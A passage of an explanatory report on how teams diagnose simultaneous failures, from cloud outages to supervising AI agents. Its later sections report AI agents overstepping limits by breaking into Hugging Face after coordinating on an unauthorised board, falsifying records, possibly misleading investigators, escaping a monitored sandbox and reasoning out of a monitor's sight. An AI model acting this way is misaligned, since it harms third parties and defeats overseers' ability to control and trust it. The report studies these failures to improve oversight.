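The team also spent most of its effort on limiting the damage. At 1:19 it was discussing whether to switch off the sidebar, 17 minutes before it turned to the blog. Participants in Kerstholt's ship experiment tended to neglect this kind of stabilising action.

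### Three rescues and the cost of extra help

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* covers more companies. In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York, where each company presented a failure it had contained. David Woods, who had worked on the CES program, co-wrote the report.

In one case, engineers meant to install a web-server program on a single test machine, but the update spread to several hundred machines and the program failed to start. The monitoring tools depended on the same program, so the team lost them while its servers were going down.

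In another case, even simple commands took minutes. A program that processed logs had jammed, and a security tool was trying to log every command that engineers typed, so the commands they ran to investigate slowed the machine further.

The third team's message service was failing, although its control panel showed it as healthy and the provider said it was fine. But the team had seen errors in its own logs and knew the provider had recently had trouble in the same data centre. The team moved to a new copy of the service, which solved the problem. The Halden crews with a false valve indicator had no such obvious evidence that it was wrong.

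The companies chose these three cases, and all ended fairly well, so the cases have the opposite bias to accident files and can't show what separates good responses from bad ones. They are still evidence that one fault can disable both engineers' instruments and their repair tools, as happened to the operators at Fukushima.

The STELLA report also describes a site that engineers changed up to 20 times a day, which weakens the rule about recent changes. If 20 changes were spread evenly over eight hours, one would occur every 24 minutes, and an unrelated failure would have a 42 percent chance (10/24) of starting in the ten minutes after a change. Engineers need a plausible link between the change and the symptoms as well as close timing.

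Adding people also takes up responders' time. Newcomers need to know what has happened and what others have tried, and the people who can tell them are usually the ones closest to an answer. If the lead engineer spends five minutes briefing each of six new arrivals separately, the briefings take 30 minutes, nearly half the length of an outage like Etsy's. Delegating a task also means choosing someone, explaining the job and checking the result, and that result may no longer matter if the failure has changed in the meantime.

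To reduce this burden, managers stayed away from busy engineers, and other staff passed on news on their behalf. All the companies had also tried automation that took part in their chats, with mixed results. Maguire's *The Secret Lives of SREs* describes research on the same burden in 62 incidents at four organisations, a much broader base than three chosen cases.

### Cloudflare and the attack that never happened

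On 18 November 2025, many websites that used Cloudflare's network began returning errors. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive (Prince, 2025), explains that a change to database permissions had put duplicate entries into a file used to detect bots. The file became too large for the software that read it, and the software crashed.

| What engineers saw | What it suggested | What was happening |
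|---|---|---|
| The network failed, recovered and failed again | An attack | The database produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad |
| Cloudflare's status page went down, although it ran on separate infrastructure | Attackers had hit that too | An unrelated failure, according to Prince |
| Errors in Workers KV, a data storage service | A fault in Workers KV | Workers KV depended on the crashing software |

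Engineers were also worried about a recent series of large attacks, so this explanation came to mind easily.

Their suspicion was reasonable. Suppose they initially thought an internal fault four times as likely as an attack. Suppose also that attackers would bring down the status page in one attack out of ten, and that it would fail by coincidence during one internal fault out of 1,000. The odds of an attack after the page failed would be:

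(1 × 0.1) / (4 × 0.001) = 25 to 1

This depends on how independent the two systems were. A large outage sends many worried visitors to a status page, and they might overload it. If that happened in one in 20 outages, the odds would fall to 0.1 / (4 × 0.05), or 1 to 2, and an internal fault would still be more likely. Prince calls the failure a coincidence but doesn't explain what caused it.

From 11:32 to 13:05 the team worked mainly on Workers KV. The trouble there was a symptom, but bypassing the crashing software reduced the damage. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the bot file was the trigger, and at 14:30 they had an older version of the file in place and most traffic was flowing. Diagnosis took about two hours and the main repair less than one.

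The database change had come less than half an hour before the first errors, so following the rule about recent changes could have led responders to the cause. But the change reached the database gradually, and the network kept recovering during that time, which made a single change seem a less likely cause.

### Amazon's repair that did not end the outage

Amazon's engineers found their first fault faster, but they still had others to deal with after fixing it. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, covers the night of 19 October 2025. Two copies of an automatic program were updating the directory that tells other computers where to find DynamoDB, a widely used database. One copy was running late and overwrote a new entry with an old one. The other then deleted the old entry because it was out of date, which left the directory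 with no address for DynamoDB. The program could not repair this.

Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the directory after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The disruption lasted another 12 hours.

While the database was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's servers lost contact with many of them. When the database came back, the system tried to re-establish contact with so many servers that the attempts expired before it could finish. Engineers had no recovery procedure for this. They tried several remedies, then limited new requests and restarted some of the managing machines, which worked.

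New servers then went into service before their network settings arrived. Automatic health checks sometimes failed even when the equipment was working. The system removed working capacity after a failed check, restored it when the next check passed, and then removed it again. Like the computer that overfilled the tank in the chemical plant, it was acting on false readings. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, which ended the connection errors.

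The engineers had to diagnose the system again at each stage, because the original fault was gone and its effects had become separate problems. AWS describes the systems in detail but says little about the engineers' reasoning, so it is unclear how many wrong explanations they considered. Prince's account includes the mistaken theory and a screenshot of the internal chat.

### When engineers can undo a mistake

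Software engineers can often reverse a change, which pilots and reactor operators usually can't. Restoring an old file or switching off a sidebar can end an outage before anyone fully understands the fault, much as holding a steady nose angle could have protected Air France 447. Engineers can also use a reversible action as a test. The first Lion Air captain did this with the cutout switches, but at much greater risk.

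Reverting a faulty change doesn't always repair the damage. In an outage on 20 February 2026, Cloudflare (2026) reverted a faulty change, but about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses had already disappeared from its network. Some customers restored their own, and engineers had to restore the rest. Work to make a network more reliable can also start an outage, as it did in a disruption of about five hours at Microsoft described in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026). The engineers at the STELLA workshop considered any action much riskier when they didn't know the cause.

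More people can join the response to a computing outage than can help in a cockpit, and they can join from anywhere. Few lives are usually at stake from minute to minute, so a team can spend ten minutes testing an idea. An outage can still disrupt more important services, as when callers to organisations using Amazon's call-centre system heard busy tones.

These differences make computing outages better evidence about how people form and abandon explanations than about how boldly they should act. The engineers tended to try something and watch the result, but a pilot who did the same could run out of altitude.

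### How accurate are AI assistants?

Language models can read logs far faster than engineers, and companies already use them to investigate outages. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 754 cases covering 57 types of fault. The best scores were 78 percent on one test application and 68 percent on another. In 33 percent of cases on the first application and 29 percent on the second, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. An engineer can't easily tell such an answer from a wrong guess.

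Newer models would probably score higher, but the test was easier than a real outage in one respect, because each case was a snapshot and the system did not get worse while the model investigated.

In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on real incident reports from five cloud services, after removing sentences that gave away the answer. The models' mistakes included inventing plausible causes and naming the right component but the wrong fault. Other errors resemble those found in studies of people. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), an agent often left files unexamined and tended to choose the first abnormality it found. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) lists fixating on one early explanation among the reasoning failures of open-weight models.

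### Time saved and time lost

The Amazon study is the longest trial with working engineers, but both authors worked for the company and it had no comparison group. An assistant commented on every new ticket, usually within 36 seconds. D'Antonio and Xie saw resolution times fall after the third week, but over the whole study the average alarm ticket stayed open longer in the second phase (4.7 days) than in the first (4.2 days). The assistant may still have helped, because a ticket can stay open long after someone has found the cause, and the researchers did not measure how long diagnosis took.

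Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, tested an assistant in a copy of a company's development system. The assistant identified the cause of all ten faults the researchers introduced, although reviewers judged two of its explanations only partly correct. With only ten cases, the true success rate could be as low as 69 percent. The six engineers the researchers interviewed estimated that the assistant would save 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar problems and 2 to 5 minutes on routine ones.

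Wrong answers could cancel these savings. Suppose an assistant is right 78 percent of the time and saves 20 minutes whenever it is right. It breaks even if each wrong answer costs:

(0.78 × 20) / 0.22 ≈ 71 minutes

If it saves only 5 minutes, the limit is about 18 minutes. Cloudflare's engineers spent 93 minutes mainly on Workers KV without any misleading AI output, so a wrong lead from an AI system could plausibly waste more time than either limit.

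### A confident wrong cause

None of these studies deliberately gave a response team a confident wrong diagnosis, so they can't measure automation bias. The closest evidence comes from interviews by Senja and colleagues, in which one engineer warned that if the assistant showed high confidence too early, "we guide the team into the wrong direction". Three of the six interviewees ignored the confidence label under stress or thought it harmful, while two found it useful.

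The label measured how much evidence the assistant had collected, but engineers could easily take it as the chance that the diagnosis was right. The researchers calculated it from how many of the assistant's data requests succeeded and how many other sources the assistant had consulted. Under their rules, both of the partly correct explanations would get the top label, "Very High". The three cases with failed requests would get only "High", although their explanations were fully correct.

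An assistant can also miss a cause that lies outside the systems it can observe. In a real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that a program could not download a file it needed. An automatic clean-up rule in another system had deleted the file, but ARGUS could not observe this, and its report did not indicate that the explanation was incomplete.

Engineers can also mislead an AI assistant. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) added a user's plausible but wrong theory to ten problem descriptions, and the assistant being tested adopted the theory in two. A team that told such an assistant it suspected an attack might get the same theory back and treat it as a second opinion.

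Showing engineers the evidence may help. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes a system that lists the figures behind each suspected cause. In one example, a machine's address appeared in 15.3 percent of error records and in no successful ones. Engineers could check a figure in under 30 seconds, and they said this was the main reason they were willing to use the system. But a correct figure can still support a wrong diagnosis. The machine in those error records might be causing the failures, or it might depend on something else that is causing them.

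## What the findings imply for supervising AI systems

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little guidance. Like plant operators, people who oversee agents set goals, watch and step in when something goes wrong. But almost none of the research on simultaneous failures involved agents, so each finding needs a separate check before anyone applies it to supervising them.

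### Which findings carry over

The safest inference is that people will accept wrong results they had the means to catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw AI agents writing code. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. Manzey's students made a similar mistake when they accepted the wrong diagnosis after opening all the right readings.

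Cognitive lockup probably also affects people supervising AI agents, since four unrelated agents resemble the four unrelated subsystems in Kerstholt's ship experiment. However, a supervisor can often pause an agent with one click, which makes it easier to stabilise one problem before investigating another.

Process feel is harder to transfer to supervising AI. An operator can learn how far a seal leak lowers the water level because the physics stays the same for decades. A new version of an AI model may fail in different places from the old one, so some of what a supervisor has learned goes out of date with each update.

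The aids in the gauge experiments failed independently, so an error by one was no reason to distrust the others. The opposite may be true for copies of an AI model. Their failures aren't independent, so an operator who sees one copy misread a situation has good reason to doubt the rest.

### How many systems can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can supervise at once with a measure called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* bases it on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it going again.

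fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes:

10 / 2 + 1 = 6

An operator with six systems would spend 2 minutes on each, and the first would need her again just as she finished with the sixth, so she would be busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites research in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Four systems would occupy her for 8 minutes in every 12, or 67 percent of the time, so four is a more realistic limit.

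The formula also assumes that the systems need help one at a time. If three fail together, the second waits 2 minutes and the third waits 4. Diagnosing a fault usually takes longer than making a routine correction. If each diagnosis takes 10 minutes, the third system waits 20, and the three healthy systems all pass their neglect time while the operator works. At 10 minutes per fault, her fan-out is only 10 / 10 + 1 = 2.

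Cummings and Mitchell put this waiting into the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of 3 minutes would halve the example's fan-out from 6 to 3. Researchers estimated real waiting times in a simulation where each person supervised four armed drones that flew planned routes to their targets. Including the waits lowered predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators did not realise that a drone needed them. Predicted capacity still fell by 36 percent when the drones were set to act unless the operator objected. These reductions are calculated from measured delays, because the experiment did not add drones to find the number at which operators failed.

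People also misjudge how long a machine can work unaided. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can actually work alone from the time its supervisor thinks it can. The two most common models of fan-out overestimated how many robots people could handle. The larger the gap between the actual time and the supervisor's estimate, the further people fell below the theoretical limit.

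That gap could be large for AI agents. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions can likewise produce plausible work for an hour, and the supervisor could not tell from its pace that its neglect time had run out after five minutes.

### People who oversee several agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 software developers, 12 of them at one company. They mostly gave agents small tasks, so they could review the result afterwards instead of watching the agent work. This works for unreleased code, but it would not work for an agent that moves valves, because a reactor could overheat before the supervisor reviewed what the agent had done.

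Other developers run several agents in parallel. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a tool for this purpose, measured how many agents people ran at once and how many they felt comfortable supervising. Their comfort is weak evidence of how many they can supervise well, because *Looks Fine to Me* found little relation between people's confidence and whether they caught defects.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user of an agent has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's actions, check their accuracy and foresee their consequences. In Wickens's model these tasks compete for the same mental resources, since nearly all of them involve reading and thinking.

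*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for situations in which agents produce more than people can review. Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer would see a harmful request about once every five working days. Until one arrives, approving by reflex causes no visible problem, so her manager would have no reason to think the reviews had stopped working.

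### When copies of one model fail together

Suppose six chemical plants each use a copy of the same AI controller, and one operator supervises all six. A software update makes the controller misread a common type of level gauge. All six plants need her at once, and even if she spends only 2 minutes on each, the last one waits 10 minutes. The fan-out formula gave six as a manageable number because it assumes that the plants' problems arise independently.

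Copies of an AI model share training, and often instructions, tools and data, so one flaw can affect them all. The beta-factor model describes the same situation for pumps. Nuclear engineers can use decades of pooled records to estimate the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, but AI models change too quickly for an old estimate to be much use.

Sharing also weakens checks. Suppose each of two AI monitors misses 10 percent of bad actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 1 percent of the time. If half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw they share:

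0.05 + 0.05² = 0.0525

The second monitor then cuts misses by about half instead of by nine-tenths. An operator who sees two monitors agree should ask how different they are, as with two gauges on one pipe.

Unlike pumps, AI agents can also influence each other. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of two models, and about 95 percent ran on one of them.

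The test had given many agents impossible tasks, so the copies had the same problem as well as the same training. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board soon joined it. This shouldn't be counted as 700 separate failures. But copies of a model don't always behave alike. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never took part; whether an agent found the board seems to have mattered a great deal.

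### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident, with dates for each warning.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Incident-response leaders still did not know the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to the cybersecurity test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
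| 5 July | An alert after a shared service failed, then evidence that agents had taken control of the service | Staff took the service offline and fixed weaknesses; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual internal activity | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |
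| 20 July | Evidence that matched Hugging Face's findings | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took about a week to connect it with its own agents. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test.

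Faster reactions would not have helped much, because staff had weeks to respond. They also had alarms, but they lacked an assessment of the situation that connected the warnings. Each alert could be explained and fixed on its own, as could the rising and falling levels on separate screens at Milford Haven. The people who saw the message board in May and June did not convey its importance to those who handled the alert in July.

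This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because the table contains only the warnings that turned out to matter, while a security team at a large company also deals with alerts that lead nowhere. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

No one could have followed the agents by reading everything they sent. That was over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At 10 seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to look at them all.

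Wijk and colleagues had the same problem, so they used AI agents to analyse the records. Their model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. About 7 percent of those agents' records also contained falsified entries, although the ones they found were small and obvious. The investigators therefore had doubts about both their instruments (the records) and their diagnostic aid (the model), but they say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

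### When the monitor loses sight of the agent

Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, concludes that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

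According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. If an agent can do harder work without writing it out, a monitor that reads its reasoning has less to check.

In another test, the institute told models to try to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it succeeded in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). These figures come from the most weakly protected environment, with the model's safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts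 that needed the most complicated actions.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for harmful behaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. But the trend means that each year a human supervisor can be less confident that nothing is wrong when no alerts appear. An agent that escapes notice is a masked failure, because the alarm that should reveal it has stopped working, as happened in Ohio in 2003.

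Tests may also make an AI system look better than it is, because a model might behave differently when it is being tested. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Simulator crews expect trouble too, but being in a simulator doesn't change how their gauges behave.

### What the law and the regulators ask

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

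The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 is unusually specific about what the overseer should be able to do, and it mentions automation bias by name. Most of its requirements correspond to something in the experiments.

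| What Article 14 wants the person to be able to do | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Students using an automated procedure missed about 42 percent of low readings outside the current step |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Reminders to verify had no significant effect, while seeing the aid fail reduced errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Some people looked at readings that contradicted an aid without taking them in |
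| Disregard or override the output | People can, but 20 to 43 percent of Manzey's students followed the first wrong diagnosis they saw |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Possible if there is time and the person recognises the need, which OpenAI's on-call staff did not on 27 June |

A developer could satisfy the wording of the second row with a warning label, but a similar remedy failed in Skitka's experiment. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately. That seems better than the arrangement in Skitka's experiment, where the second member of each pair had no separate duty to check.

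The Act leaves most aviation products to aviation law. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation, which covers human factors and technical assurance for systems that assist people or work with them as a team. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA asked developers to check during operation that an AI system's inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for. This is a sensible defence against unforeseen situations, but two faults can produce a new combination of inputs that are each within their normal range.

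In 2024, nuclear regulators in the US, Britain and Canada jointly published considerations for AI, asking developers to weigh a system's autonomy against the consequences if it fails. US rules have long required a licensed operator at a reactor's controls, who must know about and consent to any use of other equipment that could affect the reactor's power. Requiring consent keeps a person in the decision, but the evidence on approving an aid's diagnosis suggests that people catch only some errors this way.

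A regulator could close part of this gap by asking how often representative operators overrode the system when it was wrong, and how long they took, instead of asking only whether a person can override it.

### Is human oversight only nominal?

Many critics think that human supervision of AI agents is often nominal, because an agent works faster than its supervisor can read, she sees mostly what the agent and its monitor show her, and she approves hundreds of harmless actions for every bad one. When an accident happens, she gets the blame for a system she barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". On this view, a nominal supervisor is worse than none, since her presence makes everyone else feel safe.

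People have rescued situations that no designer foresaw, as on the first Lion Air flight, on Qantas 32 and in the Halden run in which an operator realised that two gauges were wrong. Accident counts miss most rescues, so they understate how useful people are.

Both sides have good evidence because they are describing different jobs. The rescuers had one system to understand, instruments they could compare and the authority to depart from the plan. A person who approves an agent's actions every few minutes has little of this. The rescues therefore support giving people fewer systems to supervise and better information, but not having someone click "approve" all day, even though both count as having a human in the loop.

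Even if human overseers are ineffective, as critics argue, removing them helps only if something else can catch the errors, and AI monitors can share the faults of the agents they watch.

### Practical measures

**Independent indications** have the strongest support from accidents, because the useful clue so often came from outside the failed display. For an AI agent, these are records the agent can't write to, such as network traffic or readings from the plant's own sensors, rather than its account of what it did. OpenAI's report also recommends overlapping controls that are independent of one another. A monitor built on a different model is probably better than a second copy of the same model, but two models trained on similar data may still miss the same problems.

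Alerts need ranking because even a good monitor produces many false ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents misbehave, and a monitor flags 90 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest:

90 + 198 = 288 alerts

Fewer than a third of the alerts are real, and checking them at five minutes each takes 24 hours. OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer in its public products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the July incident. But it used only records from the incident itself, so the test didn't measure how many harmless runs the reviewer would flag. Ranking should also group alerts that may share a cause, so that 50 copies of an AI system doing the same odd thing appear as one urgent problem instead of 50 minor ones.

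*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends rules for when an agent must stop and ask a person, which weigh the disruption to that person against the risk of an irreversible mistake. Such rules help only with problems the agent recognises, so they won't stop an agent that is confidently wrong.

Automatic shutdown suits software agents better than aircraft, because most of them can stop without causing an accident. An agent that runs a plant needs a defined safe state, since stopping halfway through a valve sequence could be worse than finishing it. Tests of risky abilities could stop by default after a serious alert unless someone with authority decides to continue. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of its own tests took action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)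 reports that AISI tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and rethought the tests before resuming most of them. Such a pause delays research by some weeks, which is a small loss compared with the harm from a break-in.

Anyone planning to rely on a person to take over should first measure how long the takeover takes. The test should use ordinary operators who don't know what will fail, and it should include the misleading alerts that would accompany the fault, which Boeing left out of its testing for the 737 MAX. The slowest times matter more than the average. If a system stayed safe for 30 minutes, that would have been long enough for the average Halden crew facing the hidden tube rupture, but not for the slowest. The fan-out formula should also use these times instead of the interaction time measured in routine conditions.

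Drills have some of the best experimental support, from the studies of pilots given varied practice and students who had already seen an aid fail. In a drill for people who supervise AI, one agent could make a mistake that a monitor misses while a second, unrelated agent asks for help. Running the drill with and without the second agent's request, as the Halden researchers did with their scenarios, would show how much the combination adds to the difficulty. Teams would need to repeat the drill whenever they replace the model, because practice with the old model's mistakes may not prepare them well for the new one's.
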